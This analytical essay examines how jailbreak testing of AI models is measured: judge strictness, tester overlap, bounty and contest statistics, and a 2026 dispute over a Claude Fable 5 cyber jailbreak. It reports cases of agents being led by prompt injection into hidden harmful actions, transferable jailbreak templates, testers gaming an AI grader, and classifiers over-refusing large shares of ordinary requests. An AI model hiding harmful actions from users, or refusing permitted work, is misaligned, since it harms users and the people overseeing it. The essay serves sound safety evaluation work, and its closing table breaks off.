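Even judges who agree that a jailbreak works may disagree about how much it matters. The draft scale that Anthropic proposed in 2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Anthropic hopes that developers and governments will eventually share a common standard. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
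- **Breadth of capability gain:** how many different attack tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0, regardless of its other qualities. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so two raters who differ by one level disagree substantially.

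After adding up the scores, the rater may raise the level but may not lower it. The rater might raise it because the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other known problems. This rule protects against complacency, but a rater who thinks the level is too high might still get around it by lowering the score on one axis, as the CVSS rater chose an arbitrary answer to force a low score.

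Ratings also depend on the date. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that enables a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, the jailbreak would have given attackers something no other tool could. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Two raters can therefore assign different levels if they have different tools in mind.

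Discoverability may be the hardest axis to score consistently. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is public or nearly as easy to find, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work. The rater is in effect guessing the detection probability, which researchers have struggled to measure even with thousands of vulnerability reports.

Anthropic's proposal reports no test of whether different raters give the same jailbreak the same level. Such a test would take little effort and could use Wunder and colleagues' design almost unchanged. Several people would separately rate the same few jailbreaks, then rate some of them again months later.

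### How the judge changes agreement between testers

Suppose two testers, E and F, each try to get dangerous advice from the same chatbot on the same 12 subjects. Each submits one transcript per subject, and successes on the same subject count as the same vulnerability, so matching them requires no judgment. A loose judge counts any answer that is not a refusal as a success, while a strict judge counts only advice that is accurate and detailed enough to use.

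| | Loose judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes for E | 10 | 4 |
| Successes for F | 10 | 3 |
| Subjects on which both succeed | 9 | 1 |
| Subjects on which at least one succeeds | 11 | 6 |
| Any-two agreement | 82% | 17% |
| Detection probability implied by the agreement | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Testers needed to bring the chance that all miss under 5% | 2 | 9 |

With the loose judge, E and F look almost interchangeable, and two testers seem to be enough. When the strict judge scores the same transcripts, E and F seem to have found mostly different weaknesses, and nine testers are needed even if all the weaknesses are equally hard to find.

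A strict judge can also raise agreement. Suppose E and F try 20 subjects instead of 12, and each has ten successes under a loose judge. They share only two, so their agreement is 2/18, or 11%. If a strict judge keeps the two shared successes and one other from each tester, agreement rises to 2/4, or 50%. An organiser therefore can't correct for a judge's strictness without looking at which findings the judge removed.

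Inconsistent judging lowers agreement the same way unreliable attacks do. If testers E and F find exactly the same failures, but each has a different judge who independently accepts two thirds of them, measured agreement is only 50%.

The same choice affects null results. A developer who tightens the definition of success after an exercise may turn a few findings into none. That null result shows only that the testers didn't produce a failure that met the stricter definition, which they may not have been trying to do.

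### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers who want a reliable measurement usually treat disagreement between judges as error. *JailMeter* asked three people to judge whether each of 100 responses captured the harmful intent and gave a complete, clear answer. The three judges agreed closely, which *JailMeter* presents as confirmation that the criterion is objective. On this view, a low kappa means that the instructions are vague or the judges careless, and researchers should fix it by writing a better rule.

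High agreement shows that people can apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Judges would agree almost perfectly, but their judgments would not measure safety.

Weidinger and colleagues treat disagreement as information about whose standards apply, and their arbitrators weighed the judges' reasons instead of counting votes. If one judge in five recognises an insult because people have used it against them, a majority vote will always discard that judgement. The drawback of weighing reasons is that a developer must still decide whether to change the system, and somebody has to choose whose judgement counts.

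The evidence suggests that some disagreement is error and some reflects different standards. Disagreement about scope in CVSS ratings was mostly error, since people split in the same way whatever the right answer was. When one person changes their own rating after nine months, differences between people can't explain it, though that person's standards may have changed. In *STAR*, by contrast, people inside and outside the targeted group objected to different things and could explain why.

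Asking judges to rate some transcripts twice would help show whether they disagree because they have different standards or because their own ratings are inconsistent. If a judge disagrees with their own earlier ratings as often as with another judge's, there is little sign that the judges have different standards. If each judge is consistent but they disagree with each other, a clearer rule might lead them to agree, or they might have a difference in values that no wording would settle. *STAR* could not make this comparison because no participant saw the same conversation twice.

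## Whether different people find the same failures in AI models, 2022 to 2026

To test directly whether people find the same failures, a study would have several testers search the same version of an AI model separately, with equal time and the same choice of targets, and would publish how many of them found each failure. Lin and colleagues did something close to this with ten professionals on a university network. A search for a study that did this with an AI model found none, though one may exist. For now, the closest evidence comes from large exercises whose organisers counted attempts and successes for other purposes.

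### Crowdworkers in 2022

In Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, about 50 of the 324 testers made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Those 50 averaged roughly 620 attacks each, while the others averaged fewer than 30.

Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how effective each tester was, using an automated score for the most harmful reply in each conversation. They found that some testers were particularly effective and others were not, but allowing for these differences did not significantly change the comparisons between models. The estimates don't show whether the effective testers found the same failures.

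Ganguli and colleagues also made a map that placed conversations with similar content close together. One cluster held 916 attempts to obtain personal information. The map's colours show how successful each attack was, not who made it, so those attempts could have come from hundreds of people or from a few. Even one tester could produce a large cluster, since some reused one template many times with small changes, probably because the researchers paid for each set of five conversations.

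The evidence is clearer that the whole crowd missed some types of attack. Ganguli and colleagues observed no attacks that asked for harmful code, even though the models had been trained partly on code. If each of the 324 testers had independently had a 1% chance of trying this, there would have been only about a 4% chance that none of them did. The instructions probably steered testers away from it by asking them to make the AI "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, also found a type of successful attack that was missing from the crowd's data. Another 324 people hired in the same way might well have missed both types.

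### Public exercises in 2023

In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red teaming exercise ever. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared it with five exercises at AI companies. They found that crowds with little time typically concentrated on the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, and that harder kinds may have gone untested.

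Testers find the same failures hard to discover, and time limits make this worse, so members of a crowd can find many of the same failures without having looked for the harder ones.

Other public contests include HackAPrompt, in which people competed to make language models disregard their instructions, and Adversarial Nibbler. According to Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, the organisers of Adversarial Nibbler recruited people from diverse communities to expose weaknesses in text-to-image models. The total numbers of participants and successes in such contests can't show whether people found the same failures, since a thousand successes could be a thousand different failures or the same one found a thousand times.

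### The Gray Swan contests

The company Gray Swan AI runs public contests in which people attack AI agents for prize money. AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have sponsored these contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for instance by getting a medical clerk agent to disclose another patient's records.

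*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later contest that covered only prompt injection. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful without revealing this to the user in its reply.

| | Contest of spring 2025 | Prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
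| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Share of activity from the 50 most active people | not given | about 88% |
| People who found each failure | not given | given only for five groups of similar attacks |

In the 2025 contest, participants repeatedly broke every model in every kind of scenario. The 22 models and 44 scenarios made 968 combinations, with an average of about 64 successes each. In the later contest, the average was about 19. Neither paper's main text reports whether the successes against a given combination came from one person or many.

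Gray Swan probably has the records needed to check whether different people find the same failures. Dziemian and colleagues know how many people attacked each model (130 to 160 for most) and how much each person contributed. Counting how many people succeeded against each model in each scenario would take little extra work, and the counts would be the best evidence so far.

The number of successful attacks grew at a fairly steady rate throughout the later contest. Attacks adapted from earlier successes also counted, so this growth doesn't show that participants were still discovering new weaknesses.

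### A few people with most of the successes

The 50 most active participants in the prompt injection contest were about 11% of the entrants but made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 people averaged about 79 attempts and 2.5 successes.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The number of attempts they made could explain much of this influence, however. The top 50 participants by attempts made about the same share of all attempts as the top 50 by successes had of all successes. If the two groups were largely the same people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. But they may have chosen harder targets, in which case they were more skilled than this comparison suggests.

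Uneven effort makes overlap hard to interpret. There were about 450 combinations of model and scenario, so someone who made 79 attempts could have tried at most 79 of them. Two occasional participants might share no successes because they never attacked the same target. A fair comparison would include only people who had made a serious attempt on the same model in the same scenario.

### The closest thing to a count of finders

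Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes in wording. They used a program to measure how similar the texts of successful attacks were, and linked those above a set level of similarity. This produced five groups:

| Attacks in the group | Scenarios | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
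| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Four of the five groups, including the one that worked in the most scenarios, each came from a single person. If one participant in 464 finds such an attack, a tester has about a 0.2% chance of finding it, and it would take nearly 1,400 independent testers to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%.

That number is probably much too high, because most participants barely searched. Counting only the 50 most active people gives a detection probability of 2% and lowers the number of testers to 149. The groups also seem to come from a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each model in each scenario, so it may have left out other people who used the same wording.

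More importantly, the grouping depends on wording, so two people who exploit the same weakness in different words would not appear in the same group. In the scenarios where one person's 63 attacks worked, other participants may have succeeded in other ways. The overlap between participants could therefore be very low if each particular attack counts as a finding, but high if a finding is a given model failing in a given scenario. Usability researchers had the same trouble when they matched problem reports.

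A developer needs both counts. One success by any route shows that an agent can make an unauthorised payment. But to learn whether a fix has closed every route, the developer needs to know how many different attacks work and how many of them only one person found.

The group with nine contributors may also not represent nine independent discoveries. Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could have come up with similar attacks because they already knew the same techniques.

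### Attacks that work on other models

Organisers of both contests took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. In 2025, attacks that had broken the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

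Dziemian and colleagues replayed their sample of 2,679 attacks on 15 models. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The model that an attack had first broken made a large difference:

- The sample included 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model. On each of the other models, between 44% and 81% of them worked.
- It also included 276 attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B. On Claude Opus 4.5, 0% of them worked, to the nearest percentage point.

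These rates describe weaknesses that models share and don't show whether different people find the same ones. Four of the five groups had a single author and worked on between five and nine models, which gives a rough idea of how many models one person's attack can work on.

The 276 attacks show how a null result can mislead. Participants had already broken Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. If all 276 attacks failed on that model, the rule of three would put their success rate there below about 1.1%. But that bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, which people had written for a much weaker target.

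### What distorts a count of shared findings

Even if an organiser publishes how many testers found each failure, the figures can be misleading, partly because testers often have separate assignments. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI first decides which subjects need testing and then chooses people to suit them. For GPT-4 it gave priority to subjects such as natural science and cybersecurity, and for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. The overlap between such specialists' findings does not show how likely a tester is to find a failure unless at least two of them tested the same subject.

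Prizes can also hide repeated discoveries. Suppose ten testers each have a 30% chance of finding a failure, so each failure has three finders on average. If the organiser pays only for the first report, the others have no reason to submit theirs, and every failure appears to have one finder. The organiser would then estimate the detection probability at 10% and think that a null result needs 29 testers, when nine are enough. Gray Swan's 2025 prizes included awards for the first success against a target, but they also rewarded speed and the total number of successes, so participants still had reasons to attack targets that others had broken.

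Sharing has the opposite effect. Suppose one of 50 testers discovers an attack and posts it online, and 20 others copy it. The records list 21 finders out of 50, which suggests a detection probability of 42% and a need for only six testers. But only one tester discovered the attack independently, so the better estimate is 2%, which means 149 testers are needed. An organiser can reduce this error by asking testers where they got each idea and comparing the dates of their reports.

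Cleaning the data can also remove real overlap. Dziemian and colleagues deleted duplicate attacks, which used identical text against the same model in the same scenario. This is sensible for counting different attacks, but if two people had entered the same text, only one person's attack would remain in the records.

Chance also affects who finds a failure. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed each attack on the model it had originally broken, many did not work again, although at least half did on the Claude and GPT models. Two people may therefore try the same idea, but only one may be recorded as finding the failure.

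The results also depend on how success is defined. Only about 24% of the attempts that made Claude Opus 4.5 take the harmful action also met the conditions for the agent's reply. Counting the harmful action alone would have given roughly four times as many successes on that model, and some failures would probably have been found by more people.

### Who the testers are

In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues describe two kinds of human team. Companies choose some teams for expertise in subjects such as medicine, law or national security, and recruit others as a crowd, through an online work platform or at an event. Experts usually had more time, and some could use versions of the model without its safeguards. Crowds had strict time limits and could use the model only through an ordinary interface. So when an expert finds something that a crowd missed, the reason may be knowledge, time or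 access.

A crowd can also be less varied than its size suggests. All the testers in Ganguli and colleagues' exercise lived in the United States. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, about two thirds had a degree, two were 65 or older, and one was Hispanic. The researchers collected the answers anonymously, so they could not check whether people from different backgrounds made different attacks.

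Ahmad and colleagues recommend varying a team by profession, education, gender, age, location and language, depending on the system. At OpenAI, however, internal staff usually decide first what to test, because they know the model best, and outside testers can then suggest other areas. If the staff overlook a subject at the start, they may also fail to recruit anyone who would notice.

### The case for experts

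Experts can recognise failures that other people can't, such as chemical instructions that would work. OpenAI asked scientists to help test how well its o1 models could develop procedures for biological experiments. Ordinary users would have been little help with this testing.

Experts also tend to spend longer on a problem. Feffer and colleagues found that specialists and academics explored different risks from crowds, and in more detail. A thousand people with ten minutes each may not find a weakness that takes a specialist days to find.

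Experts are expensive and may think alike. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their testers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. Lin and colleagues paid each security professional $2,000, which would have bought more than 1,000 conversations at those rates. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics. They argue for teams that combine technical staff with people from other disciplines, but do not measure how much more such teams find.

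### The case for many ordinary users

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that the choice of testers can leave whole kinds of harm out of a search. He uses "threat-model coverage gap" to mean the difference between the people the designers had in mind and the people who use the system. If the designers write a list of harms in English with American law in mind, searching that list more thoroughly won't reveal the harms it omits.

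Gaikwad compares this with earlier failures in other fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated blood oxygen monitors mostly on people with light skin. A later study found that the monitors missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Gaikwad says the tests in both cases were sound for what they covered.

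Gaikwad accepts that complaints after release can help developers learn about missing harms and correct the system. But databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so he expects them to miss harms to people whom those outlets rarely cover.

His own evidence is limited. He took 75 harmful requests from a standard English test and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in six languages. None of the English requests produced an unsafe answer, but 35 of the 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog did (9.3%). One program translated the requests and another judged the answers, with no check by native speakers. The 375 results are also not fully independent, because they come from the same 75 requests in five languages.

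The experiment suggests that a model may fail in one language even if testing found no failures in another. It gives less support to the claim that people from different backgrounds discover new kinds of harm, because it involved no human testers and every request came from the existing English list. Gaikwad chose the languages, and an automated process then found the failures.

Gaikwad says he would be proved wrong if, for example, an automated attacker working only from an English-centred list found harms specific to non-Western settings as often as people from those settings did. Researchers could help fill the gap in the evidence on how far human testers' findings overlap by giving local users and outside experts the same model and equal time, then counting the failures that only one group found.

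*Reality Check* proposes using red teaming to identify failures, then field testing, in which people use the system normally, to learn how often they occur. An expert can show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, but estimating how many patients would receive it requires a sample of ordinary users. Ordinary use is a poor way to find rare jailbreaks, though, because most users aren't looking for them.

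A small team that searches more areas searches each one less thoroughly. Suppose a chemist has a 30% chance of finding one weakness and a Swahili speaker has a 20% chance of finding another, and neither can find the other's. A team of ten chemists would miss the chemical weakness 3% of the time and would always miss the Swahili one. A team of five chemists and five Swahili speakers would miss the chemical weakness 17% of the time and the Swahili one 33% of the time. It would take nine chemists and 14 Swahili speakers to bring the chance of missing each weakness below 5%.

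## What failed searches for jailbreaks turned out to show, 2024 to 2026

Participants in the Gray Swan contests broke AI models thousands of times. Other searches have not found what developers fear most, a universal jailbreak that works on most forbidden requests. Anthropic published the results of two such failed searches, one on a prototype defence in early 2025 and one on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Outsiders reported a success within about a week of each announcement, but the 2025 success was against a different version of the defence and the 2026 success was narrower than a universal jailbreak.

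### The bounty on the prototype

Anthropic built prototype Constitutional Classifiers, which check a model's inputs and outputs, to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-month bug bounty in which people tried to get past them.

Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, choosing most of them by an AI model's scores for effort, skill and ethics. Each tester got the same ten forbidden questions. The top reward was $15,000, and reports that answered only some of the questions earned less. An AI grader compared the answers with those from a version of the model without safeguards and accepted any that scored at least half as high. For most of the bounty, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit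 once.

The testers sent in 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total time spent from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 testers reported. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, though those 69 testers may have overstated their hours. That is an average of about 26 hours for each of the 183 people they counted as active.

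None of the 183 testers succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such tester would succeed is 1.6%, by the exact form of the rule of three. But the bound depends on who counts as a tester. Sharma and colleagues counted anyone who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times, which a person could do in one sitting. If effort was as uneven as in the Gray Swan prompt injection contest, and only 50 of the 183 searched seriously, the bound rises to 5.8%.

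The pay was also modest. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, while Lin and colleagues paid their security professionals at least $200 an hour. Sharma and colleagues accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

### How the null result depended on the definition

The number of successes changes with the standard:

| Standard for success | Reports that met it |
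|---|---|
| All ten questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model | 0 |
| At least seven questions, with at least half the detail | 9 |
| At least six questions, with similar detail to an unguarded model | 0 |

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of queries in a subject, so a report with nine answers could have met their definition and still counted as a failure. But they believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores indicated, because testers had found ways to satisfy the grader without getting dangerous instructions.

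One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had connected the classifiers to the model, which let testers receive up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after a classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count it as a success, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but an attacker can exploit a flaw anywhere in the system. Counting the report as one success in 183 raises the upper bound from 1.6% to 2.6%.

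Success also depended on the choice of questions. A tester had to get answers to all ten, so the hardest one or two largely determined whether anyone could succeed. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy. No tester could jailbreak a model that refuses every request, so a failed search is hard to interpret without knowing the refusal rate.

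### The public demo of an updated version

Anthropic then improved the classifiers. In automated tests, the new version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. From 3 to 10 February 2025, the company let the public attack a demo of the updated system. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, gives the results.

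The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Participants had about 3,700 hours of practice between them by the end and had exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the system. For five days nobody passed all eight levels. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants did:

- One used a universal jailbreak.
- One used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer for the last.
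- Two used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

The participant with the universal jailbreak was a team of two, which counts as a single campaign. On the third day, Anthropic promised $30,000 in prizes, and it ended up paying the four winners a total of $55,000.

If Anthropic had ended the demo after five days, it could have reported about 2,600 hours of searching in which nobody passed every level, assuming people worked at an even pace. The upper bound on a participant's chance of passing would have been 0.9% if all 339 had started by then, and higher if fewer had. Two days later, four of the 339 (1.2%) had passed. This is consistent with the bound, which applied only to campaigns of up to five days.

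The number of participants is uncertain. Anthropic writes that 339 people tried to jailbreak the system, but a chart in the same post gives 339 as the number who passed the first question. The count may leave out people who tried but never passed that question. If 1,000 people tried, one universal jailbreak would be a success rate of 0.1% instead of 0.3%.

### What the demo implies about the bounty

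The demo makes it possible to ask how often a search as large as the bounty would have missed a weakness as hard to find as the one in the demo. If one tester in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, the chance that 183 independent testers all fail is $(1-1/339)^{183}$, or 58%. The same calculation works with hours, if success is equally likely in every hour of searching:

| Successes counted in the demo | Success rate per participant | Chance that 183 testers find nothing | Chance of finding nothing in 4,720 hours |
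|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (universal) | 0.3% | 58% | 28% |
| 2 (with the borderline case) | 0.6% | 34% | 8% |
| 4 (everyone who passed all levels) | 1.2% | 11% | 0.6% |

The first row is closest to the bounty's goal of one jailbreak that answers every question. Bounty testers spent 26 hours on average, compared with 11 for demo participants, so the null result looks more informative when effort is measured in hours.

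Neither unit is quite right. If every hour of the demo had been equally likely to produce a success, and people had worked at an even pace, the chance that all four successes would fall in the last two of seven days was $(2/7)^4$, or 0.7%. People probably learned as they went, so one person's twentieth hour of searching may be worth more than another person's first. They may also have worked harder after Anthropic announced the prizes.

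One success in 339 also gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 1.6%. The chance that 183 testers would all fail is 99% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end.

Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that the prototype had no universal jailbreak these testers could find and that it was as breakable as the demo, at one success in 339. At the demo's rate, the chance of 183 failures in a row is 0.58, so after seeing them, that person should raise the probability of the first possibility from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.58), or 63%. If the demo's rate were instead taken as four successes in 339, the probability would rise to 90%.

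### Why the two tests are not alike

The demo differed from the bounty in several ways. Anthropic had changed the classifiers, and the new version let through far more ordinary traffic. The demo covered one kind of weapon instead of four. Demo participants could use an automated grader after each attempt, while bounty testers generally got feedback once per report. Sharma and colleagues' paper, which describes the attacks that had come closest, was also public by the time the demo opened.

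These differences probably all made the demo easier. Anthropic points out that the grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get, since an attacker could check dangerous instructions only by trying to follow them. The grader made mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that only 0.26% of its results would have changed on a second run. Other differences favoured the bounty testers, who had two months and had been through a selection process.

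The universal jailbreak in the demo therefore shows that a search of the bounty's size could easily have missed a weakness in the prototype, if there was one and it was about as hard to find. It does not show that anyone did overlook a universal jailbreak there.

Sharma and colleagues had also replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts against an improved system, and fewer succeeded than on the prototype. They warned that the result might not be representative, because the testers had never targeted the improved system. When people attacked an updated version directly, they jailbroke it within a week.

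### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

If testers always succeed in the end, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests developers' safeguards by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and over 7 hours in the second. UK AISI's testers still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

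This measure has three advantages over a null result. It is a number that can rise as defences improve, it includes the tester's skill and effort, and it gives readers no reason to treat a failed search as proof of safety.

The two times measure slightly different things, however. The expert broke the first system with an already public vulnerability but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. The ten minutes therefore include finding and applying the known vulnerability, but not the time someone else spent discovering it. An expert who had not known where to look might have taken much longer.

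UK AISI's comparison also seems to rest on one search of each system. If the two systems were equally strong and success were equally likely at every moment of a search, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in about 2% of comparisons. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but a single time is a poor estimate of the average. Assuming a constant chance of success, one success after 7 hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours.

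Not all safeguards improved at this pace. UK AISI found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that it was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology. It found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack ($R^2$ = 0.097). Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into the defence.

UK AISI had also tested other prototypes of the Constitutional Classifiers, according to Anthropic's acknowledgements. If AISI counts those prototypes among the systems it has tested, its experts found universal jailbreaks in versions closely related to the one that 183 bounty testers failed to break.

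### Fable 5's launch claims

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners. Because Fable 5 was available to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic said at the launch that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours and that external red teams had found none either, ITPro reported. Its *System Card* (2026), a technical account of the two models, concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

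A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's response that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that persuading the model to continue after a refusal did not amount to defeating the separate classifiers. Whether he had found a vulnerability depended on which safeguard counted and how useful the output had to be.

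### Amazon's finding and the government's order

Amazon's researchers then got Fable 5 to give them cyberattack information that its safeguards should have withheld. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior US officials about this, including the Treasury Secretary. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

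The accounts of what happened differ:

- **The government.** David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote that "a highly credible trusted partner" had come forward with a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He thought it inconsistent for a company that stresses safety to call the jailbreak unserious.
- **Amazon.** A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It is unclear whether officials had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and also competes with it.
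- **Anthropic.** In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It did not think this justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Even the sequence of events is disputed. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while a source close to the company told *Fortune* that Anthropic had 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a security threat. Financial Express relays a report that officials suspected a group linked to China of using the same method. The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic said nobody had raised it with the company.

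Anthropic published a fuller account on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration code.

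### What the finding showed

Anthropic and the government agreed that Amazon had got past a safeguard. They disagreed about what followed from it.

Anthropic argues that one narrow jailbreak does not contradict its null result, which concerned universal jailbreaks. It had also said at launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks. It sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a "safety margin", so a jailbreak can get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous. In its view, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of this minor kind.

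The comparison with weaker models supports this view, because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. Researchers who want to prove that a bypass exists can stop once they have done so, so their examples may not be the worst the method can produce.

The government's reaction makes more sense if the bypass was a sign of how much the earlier testing had missed. Testers had spent thousands of hours red teaming before the launch, and Amazon's report reached officials two days after it. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the method. Either the earlier testers had missed a method that another competent team could find, or someone had reported it and Anthropic had judged it not severe enough to block, a judgement the government did not share.

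Anthropic and its partners proposed a severity scale after the episode, partly because nobody had decided beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding work. The company says that when the classifier fails, the answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. The 99% figure applies only to Amazon's method.

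### What people found afterwards

Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but his post, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives no test results.

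On 30 June Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but new claims of narrower jailbreaks continued. Hall's 11 old jailbreaks had worked before the shutdown. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported that a security researcher claimed another jailbreak two days after the model returned, though this claim is unverified.

The failure to find a universal jailbreak still helps show how Fable 5 compares with earlier systems. One expert took 7 hours to break the second system in UK AISI's comparison. If equally skilled testers could break Fable 5 in 7 hours on average, the chance of finding nothing in 100 hours would be less than one in a million. So Fable 5's cyber safeguards were probably much harder to break than that system's biological safeguards, provided that enough of the thousands of hours of testing came from people of similar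 skill. UK AISI was one of the testers, and its failure is more meaningful because it had broken every earlier system, a record that serves much like a successful positive control.

The same evidence says far less about whether a universal jailbreak exists. Anthropic itself thinks it likely that someone will eventually find one.

### What the published null results leave out

Sharma and colleagues published the number of testers in the 2024 bounty, so readers can calculate a bound for it, which they can't do from Anthropic's statement about Fable 5.

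| | Bounty on the prototype | Public demo | Fable 5, statement of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
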